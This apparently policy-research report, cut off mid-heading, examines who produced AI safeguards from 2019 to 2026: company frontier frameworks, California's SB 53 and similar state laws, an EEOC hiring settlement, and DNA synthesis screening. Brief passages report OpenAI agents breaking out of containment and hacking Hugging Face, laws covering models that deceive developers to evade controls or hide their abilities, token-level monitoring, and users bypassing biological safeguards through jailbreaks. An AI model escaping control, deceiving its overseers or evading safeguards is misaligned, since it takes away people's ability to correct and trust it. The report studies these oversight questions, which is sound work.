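# Who produced AI safeguards against catastrophic risks and against present harms, 2019 to 2026

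## What does the claim say, and what would count for or against it?

AI safeguards are measures that limit how people build, release or use artificial intelligence systems, or that require someone to test those systems, report on them, repair them or pay for the damage they do. Between 2019 and 2026, companies, lawmakers, agencies and courts put many safeguards into force against two broad kinds of danger. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from AI-enabled biological weapons or cyberattacks, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Present harm is harm that AI systems already do to identifiable people. Examples include a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their age, a company that trains a model on private data without permission, a scammer who uses a cloned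 voice to take someone's savings, and a chatbot that harms a child.

A common claim is that safeguards against catastrophic AI risks came mainly from developers' voluntary frameworks and a few new statutes, while safeguards against present harms came mainly from lawsuits and from regulators that already existed. A voluntary framework is a company's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

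"Came from" can mean several things. If one group drafts a bill, another votes for it, and a third takes violators to court, each can fairly say the measure came from them. The claim becomes testable if it is about who put the main safeguards into force against each of seven harms: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination, privacy violations, fraud, and harm to children.

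### What counts as a safeguard, and who counts as its producer

A measure counts as a safeguard only once it is in force. A court order, a settlement term or a product change may count, but a court complaint, a subpoena or a bill does not, even if it leads to a safeguard. The producer is the actor whose decision put the measure into force, and that is often not the actor who first proposed it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, shows that different parties can propose, adopt and enforce the same safeguard. The bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source, meaning that they proposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047, but the legislature adopted SB 53 and he signed it in September 2025. Its duties became binding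 on January 1, 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, seeking up to $1 million per violation, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

This report counts whoever adopts a measure or makes it binding as its producer. The producers of SB 53 are therefore the legislature and the governor, not the advocacy groups or the attorney general. Proposals are weak evidence because there are so many of them. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Enforcement is also a poor test, because a rule can change what companies do long before anyone sues over it, and the enforcer may have had no say in what the rule is.

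A voluntary framework passes the test at the adoption stage if the company does what it has published, but it never binds anyone outside the company's control. This matters for SB 53 because legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks. They also complained that not all of the developers reported consistently or sufficiently. So one practice can have two producers at two dates, in this case the developers for the voluntary version and California for the later compulsory one.

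Some cases will remain awkward, such as when a company changes its product after parents sue but before a judge rules. The company made the decision, so it counts as the producer, but few people would call the change voluntary. Such cases need a note about the pressure on the company, and a tally that relied heavily on them would be weak evidence for or against the claim.

Whether a safeguard exists for a given harm depends on its scope as well as its date, since a law in force can fail to cover an event that people expect it to cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state took the view that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's category for loss of control covers only incidents that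 cause death or bodily injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

### The actors

Developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. State and federal legislatures write statutes. Established regulators are public agencies whose powers predate the AI system they act on. The most frequently mentioned is the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Courts settle disputes brought by plaintiffs, the people or organizations who sue, and can order a company to pay or to change its conduct. A state attorney general is the chief law officer of a US state and can sue companies under that state's consumer protection law.

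Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, deal with espionage and threats to national defence. They often work in secret, so their contribution is hard to measure. AI testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that evaluate models. Civil society includes advocacy groups, academics and unions, which make many proposals and sometimes sue.

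The same person can be at different steps for different measures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the sole enforcer of SB 53. In late 2026 Bonta and a state senator also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), but so far he has only proposed that measure. Developers can also be at more than one step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and voluntary actions that the company has taken. The actions can count as safeguards, but the principles can count only if a legislature takes them up.

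### Five legal terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually define it by the computing power used in training, and SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 elementary calculations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

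A frontier statute is a law written for frontier developers and aimed at catastrophic risk. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier statutes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's design as trusting companies to devise their own risk management and giving government bodies the power to check it. Developers therefore write most of the detail even under a frontier statute.

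A statutory mandate is the set of powers and duties that a law gives an agency, and it limits what the agency can act on. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, can sue over a biased hiring tool but has no authority over a model that helps design a pathogen.

Liability is the legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain its two main forms in American law in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Under negligence, a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took all due care. In both, the injured person must show that the developer's conduct caused the injury, which is hard when a thief used a chatbot that the victim never saw. They add that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its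 industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A voluntary practice that most developers share could therefore acquire legal force without legislation, though in 2024 there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury of their own. A rejected job applicant can usually show one, but someone who fears that a future model will help start a pandemic usually can't.

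A law preempts another when it overrides the law of a lower level of government. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject. Two federal drafts from 2026 would go much further. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a House proposal would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. These drafts are not themselves safeguards, but if Congress passed either one, it could remove some safeguards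 as well as add others.

### A threshold and a settlement

Two measures that came into force in September 2023 are useful to compare because they differ on nearly everything the claim is about. On September 8, a federal court approved a settlement over a tutoring company's hiring software. On September 19, Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the matching protections in place. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate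 science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain security measures and filters that screen for dangerous use, to control who may bypass the filters, and to keep trying to defeat its own defences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside summary of the policy's third edition, lists this among the commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do.

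Anthropic's authority to do all this comes from its control over its own product. It calls the policy a "voluntary framework". Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and its board approves changes to the policy. If an employee reports a breach, the company investigates, corrects what it finds, updates the board every quarter and may tell the public.

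In a review of the policy's first year, included in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed a small breach. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Six months may have been the better interval, but the company could change the deadline it had missed without anyone else's permission.

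To comply with SB 53, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general can sue if Anthropic fails to follow the framework. If it falls short of the voluntary policy, only the internal procedure applies, unless the company also makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

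The hiring case instead ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. According to the EEOC (2023), iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. The EEOC first tried to settle out of court, then sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. Under the decree, the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, adopt a new anti-discrimination policy, train the people who hire tutors, and stop asking for birth dates. The EEOC would monitor it for at least five years. A company that breaks a consent decree risks being held in contempt of court, and it cannot change the terms on its own.

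By the test above, the EEOC produced this safeguard and the court made it binding. However, iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring in the United States, so the decree would mostly matter only if the company started again. The case also may not involve AI in any meaningful sense. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) presented it as the agency's first AI hiring settlement, but the law firm Akin Gump noted that it was unclear what AI tools, if any, the company had used. A rule that rejects people above a certain age needs only a date of birth. The case is therefore weak evidence about modern hiring algorithms, though it shows the legal route clearly.

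### What would refute the claim

One pair of examples proves nothing about the several hundred other measures, and it would be easy to find a pair that pointed the other way. The claim would fail on catastrophic risk if many of the main safeguards were compulsory measures under old law, such as an established regulator using decades-old powers to restrict a model because of its hacking ability, or a court ordering a developer to contain its agents. It would fail on present harm if companies had adopted many voluntary measures that demonstrably changed their conduct before any regulator or plaintiff forced them to. Published principles on fairness would not be enough. New statutes aimed at hiring tools or children's chatbots would also count against the claim, which is that safeguards against present harm came from existing regulators and lawsuits.

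"Mainly" allows exceptions, so a few contrary cases would not settle whether the claim is true. A raw count would not settle it either, because safeguards differ in reach. The iTutorGroup decree binds one group of companies, SB 53 binds every large frontier developer, and a filter inside a popular model affects everyone who uses it.

If the split holds up, at least four things could explain it. Agencies and courts may have had legal mandates that covered discrimination and fraud but not pathogens or runaway agents. Developers may have had technical expertise that nobody in government could match. Companies may have had their own reasons to write rules about future catastrophes while resisting liability for injuries already done. Or victims of present harms may have been able to organize, hire lawyers and lobby, which the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened cannot do.

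## How did company frameworks become frontier AI statutes?

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release. They also promised to guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and to report publicly on what the models could do. They agreed to prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy too, so at this point company promises covered both catastrophic risks and present harms. But the companies did not say what they would do if a test showed that a model was dangerous, and the promises created no new legal duty.

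METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In such a policy, a company says in advance which abilities would count as dangerous and what it would do if it found them. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. In 2026, Anthropic credited its own policy with encouraging both companies to follow "within a few months". The gaps were about three and eight months, and METR and several governments were pressing for similar policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic.

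A few days after Google DeepMind's release, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR could find only 12 published policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Governments organized both the White House and Seoul commitments, but each company decided whether to adopt a framework and what to put in it. This report therefore counts the companies as the producers and notes that they acted under some political pressure.

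### From a threshold to a decision

A framework is a set of if-then commitments. OpenAI went through all the steps with Astra, a model it was preparing to release in 2026.

A company framework starts with a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework, as METR reproduces it, has two. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

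Evaluation comes next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI ran more tests and concluded two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

The finding meant stronger safeguards were needed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described one, a monitoring system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models.

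Then the company has to decide whether to continue. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. The last step is disclosure, which OpenAI made in its two public statements.

At each of these steps the developer judges itself, and the safeguards apply only if it has judged the model's abilities correctly. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not under this monitoring because, as Constantin reported, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Evaluations can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards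 anyway, but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to act.

The published policies agree more on safeguards than on when to stop releasing or developing a model. All 12 that METR counted cover protections at release, internal or external oversight, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give a timetable for evaluations, and nine give conditions for calling off a release. Only eight give conditions for halting development. Seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a test can miss the abilities it is meant to detect.

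METR also listed the threats each policy covers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Two of the 12 policies, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, cover unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's also covers child sexual exploitation. The companies had made promises about bias in 2023, but their detailed rules, with thresholds and consequences, were almost entirely about catastrophic risk. That fits the common claim, though a company could have rules on bias in another document.

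### What the companies have changed since

Anthropic made the biggest retreat. Before February 2026, it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also changed a security standard meant to stop state-backed thieves from a company commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

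GovAI's reviewers first reacted negatively to this but came to largely accept it. They noted that a footnote in the earlier policy had already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones, that existing protections remained in place, and that the company now had to publish a report on its overall level of risk every three to six months. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. METR's count predates the rewrite and includes Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting, so those two totals are probably one lower now.

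On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Under the old policy, meeting even a lower research threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. According to GovAI, version 3.0 requires a company that meets the threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as "no hard commitments".

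OpenAI's changes are harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025 the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. It now allows the release of a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the original framework rated risk before and after safeguards and applied the release limit to the second rating. The April 2025 revision also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but it ended specific tests of persuasion, a category in which recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again because a document mostly from 2023 no longer suited its models.

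Google DeepMind, by contrast, strengthened its framework in April 2026. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now assesses some risks before they reach its critical thresholds and holds itself to a higher security standard for models that people could misuse. But each company can strengthen or weaken its framework whenever it likes, which is the main argument for putting the commitments into law.

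### The bill that failed

California's legislature first tried to turn company frameworks into law in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for a repeat violation.

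Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also feared that it would give the public a false sense of security.

The governor then convened a group of experts. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach that people now call "trust but verify". According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn them into law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on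 liability than SB 1047 had.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law uses the same computing threshold to select models by size and adds a revenue test that narrows it further, so his stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. But SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the penalties tied to the cost of training, which suggests that how demanding the duties were mattered at least as much as which models they covered.

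Legislators scaled back SB 53 too. According to the California Assembly analysis, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A state department may now only recommend such changes to the legislature each year.

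### What SB 53 copied and what it added

Most of the duties to publish come from existing company practice. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write and publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside evaluators and its handling of models inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. It excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and risks from lawful federal activity. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can meet this duty with a system card, the technical report that companies were already issuing with new models.

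However, companies had never had to report to the state. A developer must now tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request.

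The ban on false statements is also new as a duty specific to catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. Some whistleblower protection existed before the law. Anthropic, for example, had its own policy against retaliation. SB 53 lets employees sue. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

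The largest change under SB 53 may be that the attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the law had been in force in 2024, and Anthropic's statutory framework had included the evaluation deadline it missed, the attorney general could have sued over the late evaluations. A developer can still loosen a deadline or otherwise change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

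Companies also choose which document the law applies to. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and under the European Union's code of practice. This is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps two documents, and at both companies the more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

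### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes, which cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. According to KPMG, New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed amendments, and these amendments aligned the act with many provisions of California's SB 53. The New York act still differs in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and in setting up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

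Illinois followed with SB 315, which the legislature sent to the governor on June 26, 2026. It closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares it to federal securities law, under which a company must disclose its risks and investors judge them. Illinois also restored outside oversight of developers, which California had given up. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies this oversight as the state's addition to the model. California returned to the subject in 2026 with two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405.

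The three frontier statutes have also survived a federal campaign against state AI laws. A presidential order in December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation, but not California, New York or Illinois.

### Did the states only ratify what companies already did?

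A good deal of evidence suggests that frontier AI statutes mostly wrote existing company frameworks into law. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international measures up to June 2026, found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, and Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports Anthropic's view that the bill's requirements resembled safety testing that leading companies already did voluntarily. Companies rarely support a law that would force them to change much, but they may also have wanted a single set of rules instead of many, or rules that smaller rivals would find harder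 to meet.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company is complying. The text of the statute supports this, since it gives no agency a new power to inspect or test a model.

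Defenders of SB 53 reply that the law was never meant to settle how safe a model must be. Ziosi and co-authors argue that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, so a state should begin by making companies produce evidence. On this view, the main purpose of SB 53 is to obtain incident reports and risk summaries, and stricter rules can follow once officials know more. They concede that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One of the co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the project's advisory group has joined OpenAI, though both finished their work on the project before moving.

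The reply is reasonable as a defence of a first law, but it depends on the state checking what companies send it. The public has had little chance to judge whether it does. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 1, 2027, and the summary will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names.

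## Who produced safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons?

Biological weapons are among the threats that company frameworks cover most often. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen with AI might get advice from a general model and a design from a specialized one, but would still need physical material, which can start with DNA made to order. The people who control these stages and the people who produced safeguards for them differ from stage to stage.

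### Chatbots and other general models

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded the model weights against opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from misusing or stealing a model.

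Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required the stricter standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but the company had started preparing because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker standard, according to its technical report on the two models.

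The filters that Anthropic promises for models past its biological threshold add a check outside the model. An input filter can block a user's request before the model answers, and an output filter can cut off the answer. Even if a user gets the model to start giving a harmful answer, the output filter may still stop it. But the filters have to distinguish would-be attackers from vaccine researchers asking about the same virus, so stricter filters are likely to block more legitimate research.

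OpenAI set nearly the same threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made biological and chemical capability one of three categories that the company tracks. By the definition BGR quoted, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. In June 2025 OpenAI rated o3, then one of its most advanced models, below the threshold, but wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach it. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company was increasing its testing as a result.

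In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including its regional access restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm, but someone who did would have at least as much reason to try. OpenAI pays people to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Its latest competition offers up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak" of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, a single method that defeats them across many questions.

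Outside testers have mostly helped show why such safeguards might be needed. Christine Wormuth, president of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wrote in June 2026 that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. A good score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through the work, which also requires practical skill and access to a laboratory. Government institutes also test models under agreements with the companies, but their tests lead to restrictions only if someone acts on the results.

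At this stage, the developer nearly always produces the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, in biology or in general. Even under California's SB 53, the developer chooses the biological threshold and the filters.

### Biological design tools

Scientists use specialized models to design proteins and DNA sequences, often for new drugs. The developer of such a model can leave data on dangerous pathogens out of its training, so that the model is bad at designing them. This protection is weaker for an open model, which anyone can download, because a user who has the missing data can train the model further. The developer also can't take copies back or see how people use them.

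Governments have mostly not regulated the computer design stage. According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research applies to researchers who plan to create or modify certain dangerous agents after designing them on a computer. The policy does not prohibit the computer work itself, including developing new design software, unless it involves an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern.

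NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a way to put a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The mark is meant to make DNA suppliers more confident about what they ship. SynthID Bio is a proof of concept, so it is not yet a safeguard in force. Even a finished version would probably not help with designs from tools whose developers had left the mark out.

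### How DNA suppliers began to screen orders

DNA suppliers were screening customers' orders long before chatbots existed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the early 2000s. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try out software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, scientists showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a tiny piece of the smallpox genome, designed to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London.

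That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to head off regulation they considered ill-conceived. In 2009, two large suppliers proposed a faster and cheaper check that would have removed human experts from the process. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the suppliers dropped it within months. In November 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol. Members agreed to screen every order and every customer, have an expert review suspicious matches, and keep records for eight years.

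The US government published its draft guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and made it final in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. Much the same happened in frontier AI, where companies wrote the first rules and governments later borrowed from them. But DNA screening took much longer to become compulsory. In 2006 a federal advisory board proposed that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers, and the White House did not set out such a requirement until 2024.

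### From voluntary screening to a condition of federal funding

Concern about AI led the White House to call for a framework for screening synthetic DNA purchases in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In 2024 the White House's science policy office published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they followed the framework, but there was no formal way to check those declarations.

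The requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the AI order behind it, and on May 5 he signed a new order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. During the delay, Epstein and colleagues reported that academic researchers were confused about which rules applied. So the industry's own scheme was the main safeguard at the synthesis stage for most of this period.

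The replacement came on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), down from 200 in the first stage of the 2024 framework. They must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

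The new policy also penalizes violators, who can lose federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the screening software and try to defeat it, so suppliers' own assurances will no longer be enough. However, the requirements take effect in phases and will not all be in force until October 2027.

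王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed three scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA, taken from a report in the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but found some key terms vague and thought a determined buyer could still exploit gaps in it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers only new benchtop machines, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

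The policy works through federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that sell to both federally and privately funded laboratories may screen all customers, but NTI argues that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening.

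Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap by extending screening to the whole market. On June 3, 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The two executives gave up little by asking Congress to regulate another industry, but major DNA suppliers have also endorsed legislation. Some of these suppliers already pay for screening and have to compete with companies that don't.

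Other governments are moving slowly too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe Britain's October 2024 guidance as voluntary, with no enforcement comparable to the American funding condition. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that Britain planned tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would go further than either country's current rules by requiring every seller to screen, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins do not expect its adoption until 2027.

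American rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime. US buyers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to comply. BGI, a large Chinese supplier, already takes part in the IGSC even though China has no national screening policy.

### Can the screening catch a design made by AI?

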